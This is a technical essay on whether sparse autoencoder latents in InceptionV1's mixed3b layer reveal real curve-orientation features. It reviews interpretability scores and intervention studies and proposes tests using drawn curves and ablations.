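Adding latents won't always fix the general one either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a group of ReLU latents can single out a set of activation vectors only if no other vectors lie between them. In the example, fur adds its own direction, so a hyperplane separates fur boundaries from the others. If fur boundaries lay in the middle of the others instead, no group of latents firing together could mark all the others without also marking the fur boundaries.

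### Merged features and canonical units

An SAE can also make the opposite error and merge features that often occur together into one latent. Anders and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on toy models learn such composed features. In early vision, a colour contrast and a brightness gradient might often appear at the same position, for instance where a shaded object is seen against the sky. An SAE could then learn one latent for the pair.

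Retraining is a poor way to check whether an SAE has merged two features into one latent, because the photographs contain the same combination each time. Grouping latents that fire together has a similar weakness. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents may fire together because they describe one continuous feature or because their concepts often appear in the same input. Drawn images are more useful because they can show each feature separately. If a latent responds to a gradient with a colour contrast but hardly at all to either alone, the SAE may have merged the two. The network could still have a feature for the combination, so one would also have to check whether the SAE has separate latents for the gradient and the colour contrast.

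Leask and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single set of basic parts that every good dictionary would contain. They showed that latents change with the width of the dictionary. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it broke latents down into more specific parts.

The curve family shows why such a breakdown can be hard to interpret. A gap latent that points halfway between two curve neurons is the sum of two neuron copies, each at 0.71 strength, so a second SAE could reduce it to those copies. But on an ideal circle every direction lies between its two neighbours, so any of the latents could be broken down this way, and the breakdown alone doesn't show that the copies are more basic. In mixed3b, the better reason to treat the copies differently is that the ReLU acts on each of the ten curve neurons separately.

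### A test based on preferred orientations

Retraining could still help to decide whether the gap latents are separate detectors or slices of one continuous feature. The following test is a proposal:

1. Train about twenty SAEs with Gorton's settings for mixed3b, changing only the seed.
2. Show each one drawn curves in steps of one degree and record where every curve latent peaks.
3. Set aside the latents that copy one of the ten curve neurons. These should return on either account, and their spread between runs shows how precisely training can fix an angle.
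4. Compare the remaining latents with that spread.

If the network has separate detectors in the gaps, their latents should peak at the same angles in every run, about as reliably as the copies. If orientation is continuous and evenly represented, the peaks should shift between runs. A latent that is equally likely to peak anywhere in a 72-degree gap would have a standard deviation of about 21 degrees. The strongest response from any latent at each orientation should stay about the same across runs. Otherwise, a latent may have moved only because one of the SAEs is worse.

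When a gap has a neuron copy fixed at each end, those copies probably influence where an extra latent settles. On the ideal circle, a single extra latent in a 72-degree gap lowers the loss most at the exact middle, though one 10 degrees off centre still achieves about 93% of that saving. Even this mild preference could make the slices of a continuous feature cluster around one angle and look like a detector.

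Changing the width of the dictionary would help distinguish a separate detector from a slice of the gap. If the gap has room for two slices, their best positions are 24 and 48 degrees from one end, not the middle at 36. A separate detector at 36 degrees should stay there when other latents join it.

Uneven image statistics could also keep the angles the same between runs. Training lowers the average loss over photographs, so orientations that occur more often count for more. In the same 72-degree gap, if curves in one half are three times as common as in the other, the best position for a single latent moves about 6 degrees towards the common half in every run. Rotating each photograph by a random angle before passing it through the trained network would test this, because it makes all curve orientations about equally common without changing the network's neurons.

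| Change between runs | Separate detectors | Slices of a continuous feature |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | same angles | angles vary, perhaps around the middle of a gap |
| Wider dictionary | existing angles stay, new ones may appear | latents move to make room |
| Randomly rotated photographs | same angles | angles move if the images had pinned them |

Angles that stay fixed under all three changes would be good evidence that something in the layer distinguishes those orientations. That something might still be a double-curve neuron with one of its two peaks in the gap, so one would also need to look at the latents' encoder weights.

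Angles that vary would be harder to interpret, because even separate detectors can fail to return if they are crowded together. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes an artificial example with 100 separate features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 returned in nearly every run. The curve family is probably less crowded, because its loop extends through at least six dimensions. Running the same test on two simulated layers, one with extra detectors in the gaps and one without, would show how much variation to expect in each case.

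## Whether the latents are easier to interpret than neurons

A latent that appears in every training run may still be hard to interpret. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because latents seemed easier to interpret than neurons, and Gorton argued that this holds in InceptionV1 by showing examples of both side by side. Later work has tried to score interpretability instead of relying on examples. Latents do better than neurons on most of these scores, but the results come mainly from late layers of vision transformers, and a perfect curve detector would probably do poorly on some of the scores.

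### Judging by examples

The usual way to interpret a unit is to look at the images that excite it most. A unit that fires on 1% of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs fires on 12,000 of them, so the top 16 are a tiny and unusual sample. If the unit responds slightly less strongly to a second kind of image, the top 16 may not include any, and the unit will seem to have only one meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this kind of mistake an interpretability illusion in 2021. In the language model BERT, they found that a neuron's top sentences suggested one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons, so latents are open to the same mistake.

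Top images can also fit more than one description. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* shows a latent that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The four images that activate it most strongly all show tennis, but one has no visible ball, so the latent may respond to tennis rather than to balls. The same doubt applies to neuron 379, since many of its top images are of clocks.

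Gorton's photographs, taken from ten equal ranges of activation, are a better guide, but each range supplies the same number of photographs even though the ranges contain very different numbers of cases. If each range held half as many cases as the one below it, the lowest would hold half of all cases but supply only a tenth of the photographs. With five photographs from that range, a second meaning that accounts for a fifth of its cases would be missing about a third of the time.

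Feature visualisation may show only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings unless the researcher also rewards variety. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) showed how badly such images can mislead by building networks whose visualisations displayed arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the units behaved on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. People seem to find visualisations harder to interpret, too. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used natural images because earlier experiments had consistently found them more interpretable than visualisations.

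The choice of pairs can also bias the comparison. Picking a latent because it looks clear and then finding the most similar neuron favours the latent, while starting from a clear neuron has the opposite effect. A fair comparison needs a random sample of each, or a score for every unit.

### A comparison in an early convolutional layer

Klindt and colleagues come closest to such a comparison for early vision. They used ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took an early layer with 256 neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over all image positions. They then searched for better directions with several methods, including an SAE with an activity penalty and K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction.

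The score for each neuron or direction was the average similarity across all pairs of the five images that excited it most. Similarity was measured by comparing how the two images in a pair activate another trained network. This score replaces a person's judgement of whether the five images have something in common.

Klindt and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human data from an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly. The automatic judge chose the new image most similar to any of the nine exciting ones. In early layers of a ResNet50, its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also report agreement in the early layers of InceptionV1. The automatic judge is therefore a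 usable but rough substitute for people, and the human data cover only neurons, not directions found by another method.

The K-means directions scored highest, with a mean of −0.0159, followed by the best SAE at −0.0188 and then the neurons. The units are arbitrary, so the size of these gaps has no direct meaning. K-means directions also beat neurons on the automatic version of the choice task. Their advantage was largest when similarity was defined by average colour and smaller when it was defined by class.

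This supports the claim that some combinations of neurons in an early layer are easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. It is weaker support for SAEs, because K-means, a much simpler method, did better. K-means may have an advantage on this score, since it groups images that produce similar activation vectors in one network, and the score is higher when the images produce similar activations in another. Neither step depends on whether ResNet50 uses the directions. Even an untrained network showed the gap between neurons and K-means directions, although training shifted the directions from colour towards class.

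The test works poorly for curves because it averages over positions. In mixed3b, a full-strength response at one position would add as much to the average as 5% responses at 20 positions. An image with faint texture everywhere could therefore outrank one with a single clear curve.

Klindt and colleagues also added neurons together in pairs. For most of the 32,640 possible pairs, the sum was harder to interpret than the more interpretable of the two neurons, but for a good fraction it was easier. Pairing helped least with neurons that were already easy to interpret. If this carries over to InceptionV1, latents should help most with neurons like number 44 of conv2d1, which nobody could categorise, and least with the ten curve detectors.

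### Scores based on similar images

The Monosemanticity Score uses the same idea but counts every image instead of the top five. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it to compare neurons and latents in CLIP. For each unit, it averages the similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

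score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Here *a*ₙ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate network, usually DINOv2. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that fired at full strength on 1% of the images could score only about 0.0001, however alike those images were. The paper reports latents with a score of 1.00, so its figures presumably come from something like the formula above.

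The SAEs used two variants of TopK and had 1 to 64 times as many latents as there were neurons. The table gives the range across these SAEs.

| Layer of CLIP | Neurons, average | Latents, average | Best neuron | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0135 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.01 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Last | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.01 | 0.57–1.00 |

The paper emphasises the best units, but these are poor evidence about the rest. A latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, and any of the tens of thousands of latents in a wide SAE could be like this. The worst latents in the widest SAEs scored below every neuron, as low as −0.14. A more useful result is that about 90% of latents in the last layer scored higher than the neurons even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had neurons, so sparsity alone raised the score.

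The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 in layer 11. This is probably because these neurons' activations, unlike those in InceptionV1, can be negative. Rescaling puts an ordinary activation near the middle of the range, so every image gets substantial weight and every neuron's score is close to the average similarity of random images. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the images that activate a neuron most strongly have in common. In InceptionV1, activations are never negative and some neurons' are often zero, so the gap between latents and neurons could be much smaller there.

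Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgments. For 1,000 pairs of units, they showed raters the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority of three raters agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they were furthest apart. The average difference between latents and neurons in layer 11 is less than 0.05, so people probably wouldn't notice it.

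A curve detector would also do badly on this score, even if it responded only to curves. The images that activate it might show a clock, a cup and a car tyre, and DINOv2 would probably give these quite different embeddings. The detector could therefore score lower than a latent for parrots.

### Labelled concepts and edited images

Checking whether latents match concepts that people have already labelled avoids the need to judge similarity. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* did this for the final layers of CLIP and DINOv2, using COCO and a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. For each attribute, the researchers found either the single latent whose activity best predicted the label or a group of up to three latents, at least one of which should be active when the attribute is present.

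Groups did better than single latents, which suggests that SAEs often divide an attribute among several latents. Even the groups did much worse than linear probes trained on the labels, so the layers contained information about these attributes that the latents did not express clearly.

The researchers tested whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself by using an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If a latent represents spots, it should switch on when spots appear. After discarding failed edits, the researchers had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

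Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. With TopK SAEs for CLIP on bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A wide dictionary has many latents that correlate with a label by chance, and the best match may respond to something that appears alongside the attribute instead of the attribute itself.

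The latents weren't perfectly selective either. In the bird images, latents matched to attributes the researchers had not tried to change still switched on or off in about 21% of cases. The researchers consider this rate low, but it is high enough to make any one latent's response to a single image unreliable. The experiment had no neuron baseline, so it can't show whether neurons would have done better or worse.

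### Descriptions that predict activity

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a stricter test from language models. If a latent is interpretable, a short description of it should be enough to predict when it fires. The test works as follows:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate the latent, along with its activation in each square, and ask for a description of what it responds to.
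3. Give the language model this description and the captions from ten other images, half of them strongly activating and half random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The researchers scored 27 combinations of three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer), three image sets (bird photographs, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and object photographs from Caltech 101) and three types of SAE. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK SAEs scored at most 0.16, while matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, scored between 0.28 and 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one combination, the score fell to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the captions described.

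The validation with people is limited. Sixteen participants did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water, both of which are easy to name. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

The paper's main finding is that the usual measures of SAE quality disagree. Across the 27 combinations, the description score and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The abstract reports a general lack of correlation, but three measures did correlate strongly with one another: how many latents are active, how similar the two most similar directions in the dictionary are, and how far the directions lie from real activations.

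Some of the disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues set up the comparison. They computed the Monosemanticity Score by dividing by the number of image pairs, which penalises units that rarely fire. About half of the 12,288 latents were also active at a time in their ReLU SAEs, and about a fifth in their TopK SAEs, so these SAEs are a weak test of whether sparse latents are interpretable. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on one score.

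A smaller experiment compared latents with neurons at four depths of DINOv2, using the bird images and a ReLU SAE. These are the average description scores:

| Layer | Latents | Neurons | Neurons without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 181 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 167 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 127 |
| Final | 0.35 | 0.28 | 2 |

The latents scored higher except in layer 2, the earliest, where the two tied. But neurons received no score if their actual and predicted activations were all zero. The test keeps at most 200 units, and so few neurons in layer 2 received scores that their average depends on 19 or fewer. The tie is therefore weak evidence that SAEs don't help in early layers. On the Monosemanticity Score, the neurons scored slightly higher at every depth, as expected, because this version of the score penalises rare firing.

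### Which comparisons apply to early vision

| Study | Network and layers | Neurons compared? | Early layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | ResNet50, an early layer | yes | yes |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP, layer 11 onwards; SigLIP | yes | no |
| *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* | CLIP and DINOv2, final layer | no | no |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | three vision transformers, final layer; DINOv2 also at layers 2, 5 and 8 | in DINOv2 only | in DINOv2 only |

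Only the ResNet50 study compares neurons with an SAE in an early convolutional layer, and none of the four studies scores the latents of InceptionV1. Comparisons with transformer neurons are also weak evidence about InceptionV1. Where a transformer layer has no ReLU acting on each neuron separately, there is less reason to expect its neurons to be interpretable, so it is easier for SAE latents to beat them.

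### Why curves are a favourable case

Curves avoid most of these difficulties because a researcher can draw them with an exactly known orientation and radius. Nobody has to judge whether two images look alike, and no captioning model has to describe a curve at 20 degrees. A caption would probably just mention a curve, so all ten curve neurons and all the latents tuned to orientations between theirs would get the same description.

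With drawings, the prediction test can also be run without language. A researcher could measure a unit's tuning curve on half of the drawings, use it to predict the unit's responses to the other half, which differ in colour and thickness, and report the share of variance explained. Running this test on every neuron and latent in the 5×5 branch would show whether curve latents are easier to predict than curve neurons. As with the edited bird images, the researcher can rotate the curve and leave everything else unchanged.

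Whether a latent is easier to interpret should depend on the neuron it is compared with. A latent that copies one of the ten curve detectors can hardly be easier to interpret than the detector itself. The two single-curve latents are easier to interpret than the double-curve neuron 359, because each indicates a single orientation.

Somebody would still have to sort photographs by hand. The result could then be compared with that for neuron 379, where 55% of the output came from curves and imperfect curves. If the same procedure gave 80% for a gap latent, that latent would be easier to interpret than one of the best-understood neurons in the network. If it gave 30%, the latent would be more complicated than its clean tuning curve suggested.

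Even a latent that passed all these tests might not correspond to a unit of the network. In the earlier example of two cosine-tuned neurons that peak at 0 and 45 degrees, a weighted sum of the two could peak at any angle in between. One could write down a detector for each of the 44 whole degrees in between without training an SAE or looking at a photograph. Each detector would be as easy to interpret as the two neurons, and its tuning curve would correctly describe what it responds to, but that would not make it a unit of the network.

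## Whether later layers use the recovered features

A latent can have a clean tuning curve and appear in every training run yet play no part in what the network does next, because researchers can compute any weighted sum of a layer's activations, whether or not the next layer computes anything similar. The strongest test of a latent is to change the amount of the feature and check whether later activations change as its meaning predicts. If they do, the network uses the feature in its own computation.

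InceptionV1's design guarantees that mixed3b has some directions that a probe can read but later layers don't use. In the version that Szegedy and colleagues published, a pooling step first keeps each neuron's largest value in a 3×3 window. The next layer, mixed4a, then begins by computing 368 weighted sums of the 480 neurons. Because there are fewer sums than neurons, there are at least 112 independent directions along which one could shift the activation vector equally at every position without changing anything later, although a probe could read the size of the shift exactly.

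The 5×5 branch has only 96 neurons, so even a random direction within it probably has some effect on mixed4a. Finding that Gorton's curve latents have an effect therefore proves little by itself. The size of the effect and which later neurons it reaches matter more.

### How the network builds its curve neurons

The ten curve neurons have already been studied this way. *Curve Detectors* points out that they are shallow enough for one to trace every chain of neurons back to the input. *Curve Circuits* worked out the algorithm from the weights. Edge detectors combine into rough line detectors, which combine into cleaner lines and small curves. These then combine into the curve neurons of mixed3b. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own preferred shape.

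In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show that the weights between curve neurons rotate along with the neurons, using four whose orientations are 90 degrees apart. An early curve neuron excites the later one with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights turns by the same angle as the neurons. Olah and colleagues chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the whole family is probably less regular. They also mention that some families are missing a rotated copy.

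To check the algorithm, Olah set the weights of a blank network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1, and Cammarata extended it. The resulting network has around 50,000 weights. Its curve neurons respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, but they are less robust to colour and texture.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining neural networks, concludes that the researchers correctly identified how the curve circuit is organised. That goes a little beyond the comparison, which shows that the algorithm is enough to produce these responses, because a different circuit could produce them too. Similar responses also don't show that later layers could use the hand-made neurons. Researchers can test that by replacing the original neurons with the hand-made ones and measuring how well the network still classifies photographs.

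*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes another weakness of tracing by hand. A researcher who concentrates on a few connections ignores the others that lead into the same neuron. The paper's method prunes the network down to the connections that matter for a chosen feature and measures how well the feature is preserved at each level of pruning. The method should also work for a latent, because a latent's input is a weighted sum of neuron activations.

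### Tracing a latent through the weights

Gorton describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for this kind of circuit analysis. Drawing the same diagrams with latents in place of neurons might remove that roadblock.

Going backwards, let *W*ⱼᵢ(*p*) be the weight from neuron *i* of mixed3a, at offset *p*, to neuron *j* of the 5×5 branch. If *e*ⱼ is the latent's encoder weight for neuron *j*, the latent's own weight from neuron *i* is

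Σⱼ *e*ⱼ *W*ⱼᵢ(*p*)

Going forwards, let *F*ᵤⱼ(*q*) be the weight from neuron *j*, at offset *q*, to neuron *u* of mixed4a. The latent's weight into neuron *u* is

Σⱼ *F*ᵤⱼ(*q*) *d*ⱼ

The backward formula uses the encoder because the encoder determines when the latent fires. The forward formula uses the latent's dictionary direction, *d*, because the latent adds that direction to the activation vector. Both formulas are approximations because they leave out the ReLUs and the pooling step between the layers.

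For a latent that peaks in a gap, the backward map should show lines and small curves along the tangent of a curve at that orientation. The circle detectors in mixed4a are a natural target for the forward map because Olah and colleagues show that they combine curve neurons from mixed3b. A circle detector's weight for the latent should be largest at the part of the circle where a curve at that orientation belongs.

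A latent could pass both checks just because its weights are a mixture of two neurons' weights. Suppose that, at some position, a circle detector has a weight of 1.0 from one curve neuron and 0.8 from its neighbour. A latent that points halfway between the two neurons then has a weight of 0.71 × 1.0 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.27, which is larger than either. Any direction between the two neurons would get a sensible-looking circuit in the same way.

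Leaving the ten curve neurons out of both sums would be more informative. If the remaining neurons still give a map of lines and curves at the gap orientation, the branch has some circuitry for that orientation beyond the known family, most likely in the double-curve neurons. If the map is close to zero or has no clear pattern, the latent's circuit is just a blend of its neighbours' circuits.

### Removing a latent

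Weights show what could influence a later neuron, and removal shows how much it does. For a curve latent, the test would go as follows:

1. Run drawn curves at every orientation through InceptionV1 and record the responses of mixed4a, especially its circle detectors and any neurons that respond to single curves.
2. Run the same drawings again, but subtract the latent's contribution, *zd*, from the activation vector at every position. Subtracting it at one position isn't enough, because the pooling step may take nearly the same value from the position beside it.
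3. Repeat this with other directions, each time subtracting a vector of the same length.
4. Compare which later neurons change, and by how much.

Removing a latent will change later responses most around its preferred orientation, regardless of what it represents, because there is nothing to subtract when it is inactive. Which later neurons change is more informative. Removing a detector for curves at 36 degrees should weaken the responses of later neurons that respond to such curves and leave most others unchanged.

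Subtraction may also leave part of the signal behind. A sparsity penalty shrinks a latent's activation by λ/2, so subtraction removes too little by the same amount. This matters little for a strong curve but a lot for a faint signal in a wide gap. The alternative is to remove everything along the latent's direction, but that also damages neighbouring neurons' signals. The table shows both methods for two neurons that peak 72 degrees apart and a latent halfway between them, with λ/2 set to 0.05.

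| Curve | Activation vector | After subtracting the latent | After removing the whole direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the peaks | (0.14, 0.14) | (0.04, 0.04) | (0, 0) |
| At the first neuron's peak | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Subtraction leaves about a quarter of the signal in the gap. Removing the whole direction halves the first neuron's response to its own preferred curve and makes the second neuron's value negative, which a ReLU never outputs. An experimenter could use both methods and trust only the effects that appear with both.

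Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 96 neurons, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the weights of a later neuron. A circle detector has large weights on curve neurons, so any mixture of two curve neurons should have a much higher cosine with its weights. A better control is a different mixture of the same two neurons, such as one whose response peaks at an orientation 10 degrees from the latent's. If removing this mixture has about the same effect on the same later neurons, the test does not distinguish the latent's direction from others nearby.

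### What the reconstruction leaves out

Another test replaces the activation vector *x* with the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* and measures how much accuracy the network loses. Deleting the activations altogether gives a baseline for comparison. If accuracy is 70% with the original vectors, 63% with the reconstructions and close to zero with the activations deleted, the SAE has preserved about 90% of what the later layers need for classification.

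Even a small loss of accuracy would be weak evidence about the gaps. An SAE drops weak signals first, and curves in a wide gap produce weak signals in the curve neurons. The activity that distinguishes those orientations could therefore be in the reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, and the network might still classify most photographs correctly without it. The responses of curve and circle neurons in mixed4a would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

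One could test whether later layers use anything in the error by comparing the reconstruction with *x* plus random noise of the same norm as the error. If the reconstruction changes later responses to curves much more than the noise does, the SAE has left out a signal that later layers use. Gorton's main SAE also leaves the other 384 neurons of mixed3b unchanged, so they could supply part of any feature spread across branches.

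The reconstruction error also complicates removing a latent. Subtracting the latent from *x* keeps the error, along with any gap signal in it. Subtracting it from *x̂* leaves that signal out, so the baseline must be the network running on the full reconstruction. If removing the latent has a large effect with *x̂* but a small one with *x*, the error probably makes up for the missing latent when it is present.

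### Interventions in other vision models

Gorton's evidence for the curve latents consists of images and tuning curves. Gorton also wrote a note in 2024 on mixed5b, the last of the mixed layers, which Bozoukov cites for interpretable features from polysemantic neurons there. Use is much easier to establish in that layer, because only an average over positions and one set of weights lie between it and the class scores. If a latent's average activation is *z̄* and *w* holds the weights for a class, removing the latent lowers that class's score by exactly

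*z̄* Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

No such formula exists for mixed3b, because seven more mixed layers lie between it and the class scores.

Sharma measured the effect of removal at the same late point in another convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Sharma cited Stevens and colleagues (2025), who argue that interpretations of vision latents need controlled interventions as well as the images that activate them most. The network sorted aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 latents for 768 neurons and explained 99.8% of the variance. Sharma chose eight latents by hand, for parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

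The table gives the average drop in the correct class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). When measuring the effect of removing a latent, Sharma used the network running on the full reconstruction as the baseline. As controls, Sharma removed a random latent or blurred a random part of the image.

| Intervention | Drop in score | Drop in control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
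| Remove the latent at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Remove the latent at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the patch at that position | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 patches around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% |

The latents fire on parts of the image that matter to the classifier, but removing any single latent hardly affects the result. The largest drop was 0.237, for a latent that fires on the wings and engines of Boeing 747s. Sharma suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over many latents and positions, so removing one latent at a time underestimates what a group contributes. Blurring a patch has a larger effect than removing a latent, which fits this explanation, although blurring also destroys everything else in the patch.

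The control for removal is weak because a latent picked at random from 8,192 is probably inactive on any given patch, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. The difference between 0.098 and 0.000 therefore shows little more than that the chosen latents were active. A better control would subtract a random vector of equal length or remove another active latent, to test whether 0.098 is more than expected from any change of that size.

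Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoided the problem of reconstruction error in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They kept the original vector *x* and added only the change due to one latent:

*x*′ = *x* + (γ − 1)*zd*

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. They made the edit only where the latent was most active, just before the final layer, then used a separate decoder network to turn the result into an image. One latent seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it might have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Increasing γ for this latent turned the tail white.

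To score such pictures as explanations, they asked a language model that accepts images, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. They used 1,000 latents and five pairs of photographs for each. Guessing would give 50%. These are the percentages correct for DINOv3 on two sets of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet:

| Evidence given to the model | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
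|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, with edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, with edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding the edits to images with high and low activation helped in seven of eight cases across both transformers, but by at most one or two points. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation helped considerably more. Gu and colleagues found that edits moved their latents in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, and they attribute the failures to limits of both the SAE and the image decoder. For curves, one can rotate a drawing instead of using a decoder.

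These pictures show how the decoder renders a direction, but the decoder is not part of the vision model. Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether later layers use the features. A vision transformer keeps a summary vector for the whole image, and they trained a separate SAE on it. To find which patch latents in the preceding layer most influenced each latent of the summary vector, they multiplied each patch latent's activation by the gradient of the target latent along its direction, then summed the absolute values over the relevant patches. They then pushed the patches along a combination of the top-scoring directions, ran the final layer, decoded the result into an image and fed that image back into the model.

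Such edits moved the target latent in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. With 32 or more patch latents, they also disturbed other latents less than edits of matched strength along the plain gradient. With only a few patch latents, the images barely changed. This is good evidence that the final layer responds to groups of latents, but it doesn't show that a typical latent matters, because the selection favoured latents that strongly influence the target.

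Circuits made of latents also exist for vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes curve detectors among its case studies, but their radial plots show only how strongly the latents fire, not how later layers use them.

### When neighbouring slices hide an effect

A small effect from removing one latent is hard to interpret if the latents tile a continuous feature, because neighbouring latents may supply most of what it did. On an ideal circle with sixteen evenly spaced latents, a curve at one latent's orientation activates only that latent, and removing it leaves nothing. A curve halfway between two latents activates each at 0.51. Removing one leaves a vector about half as long, pointing 11 degrees away from the original direction. The next layer then receives input resembling that from a fainter curve at a slightly different angle.

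Averaged over all orientations, the removed latent accounts for only a sixteenth of the total activity. A drawn circle contains every orientation, so a circle detector would also lose only about a sixteenth of its input. Removing the same latent can therefore appear to matter a lot for one drawing and very little for another. Duplicate latents would hide the effect of removal even more. If two latents have the same direction and share the activity equally, removing one leaves half the signal at every orientation. This could easily happen in mixed3b, where Michaud and colleagues found many latents with a near-identical neighbour.

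Removing latents in groups avoids much of this. One could remove a single gap latent, then remove its nearest neighbours one at a time, plotting the responses in later layers after each step. If the effect at the gap orientation grows quickly as neighbours are removed, they were compensating for the missing latent. If the effect stays close to zero until a copy of a known curve neuron is also removed, later layers were probably relying on that neuron.

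But removing the whole group can only confirm that later layers use curves, which the weights into the circle detectors already indicate. To see what a gap latent adds to the ten curve neurons, one can divide its direction into two parts:

*d* = *d*(curve neurons) + *d*(other 86 neurons)

The test would subtract only *z* times the second part, leaving the ten curve neurons unchanged. If this changes mixed4a's responses to curves in the gap much more than subtracting random vectors of equal length from those 86 neurons does, later layers use a signal at that orientation that the known family doesn't carry. If the responses hardly change, and neither the reconstruction error nor the other branches carry such a signal, the latent is only a convenient summary of neurons that the 2020 team had already found.
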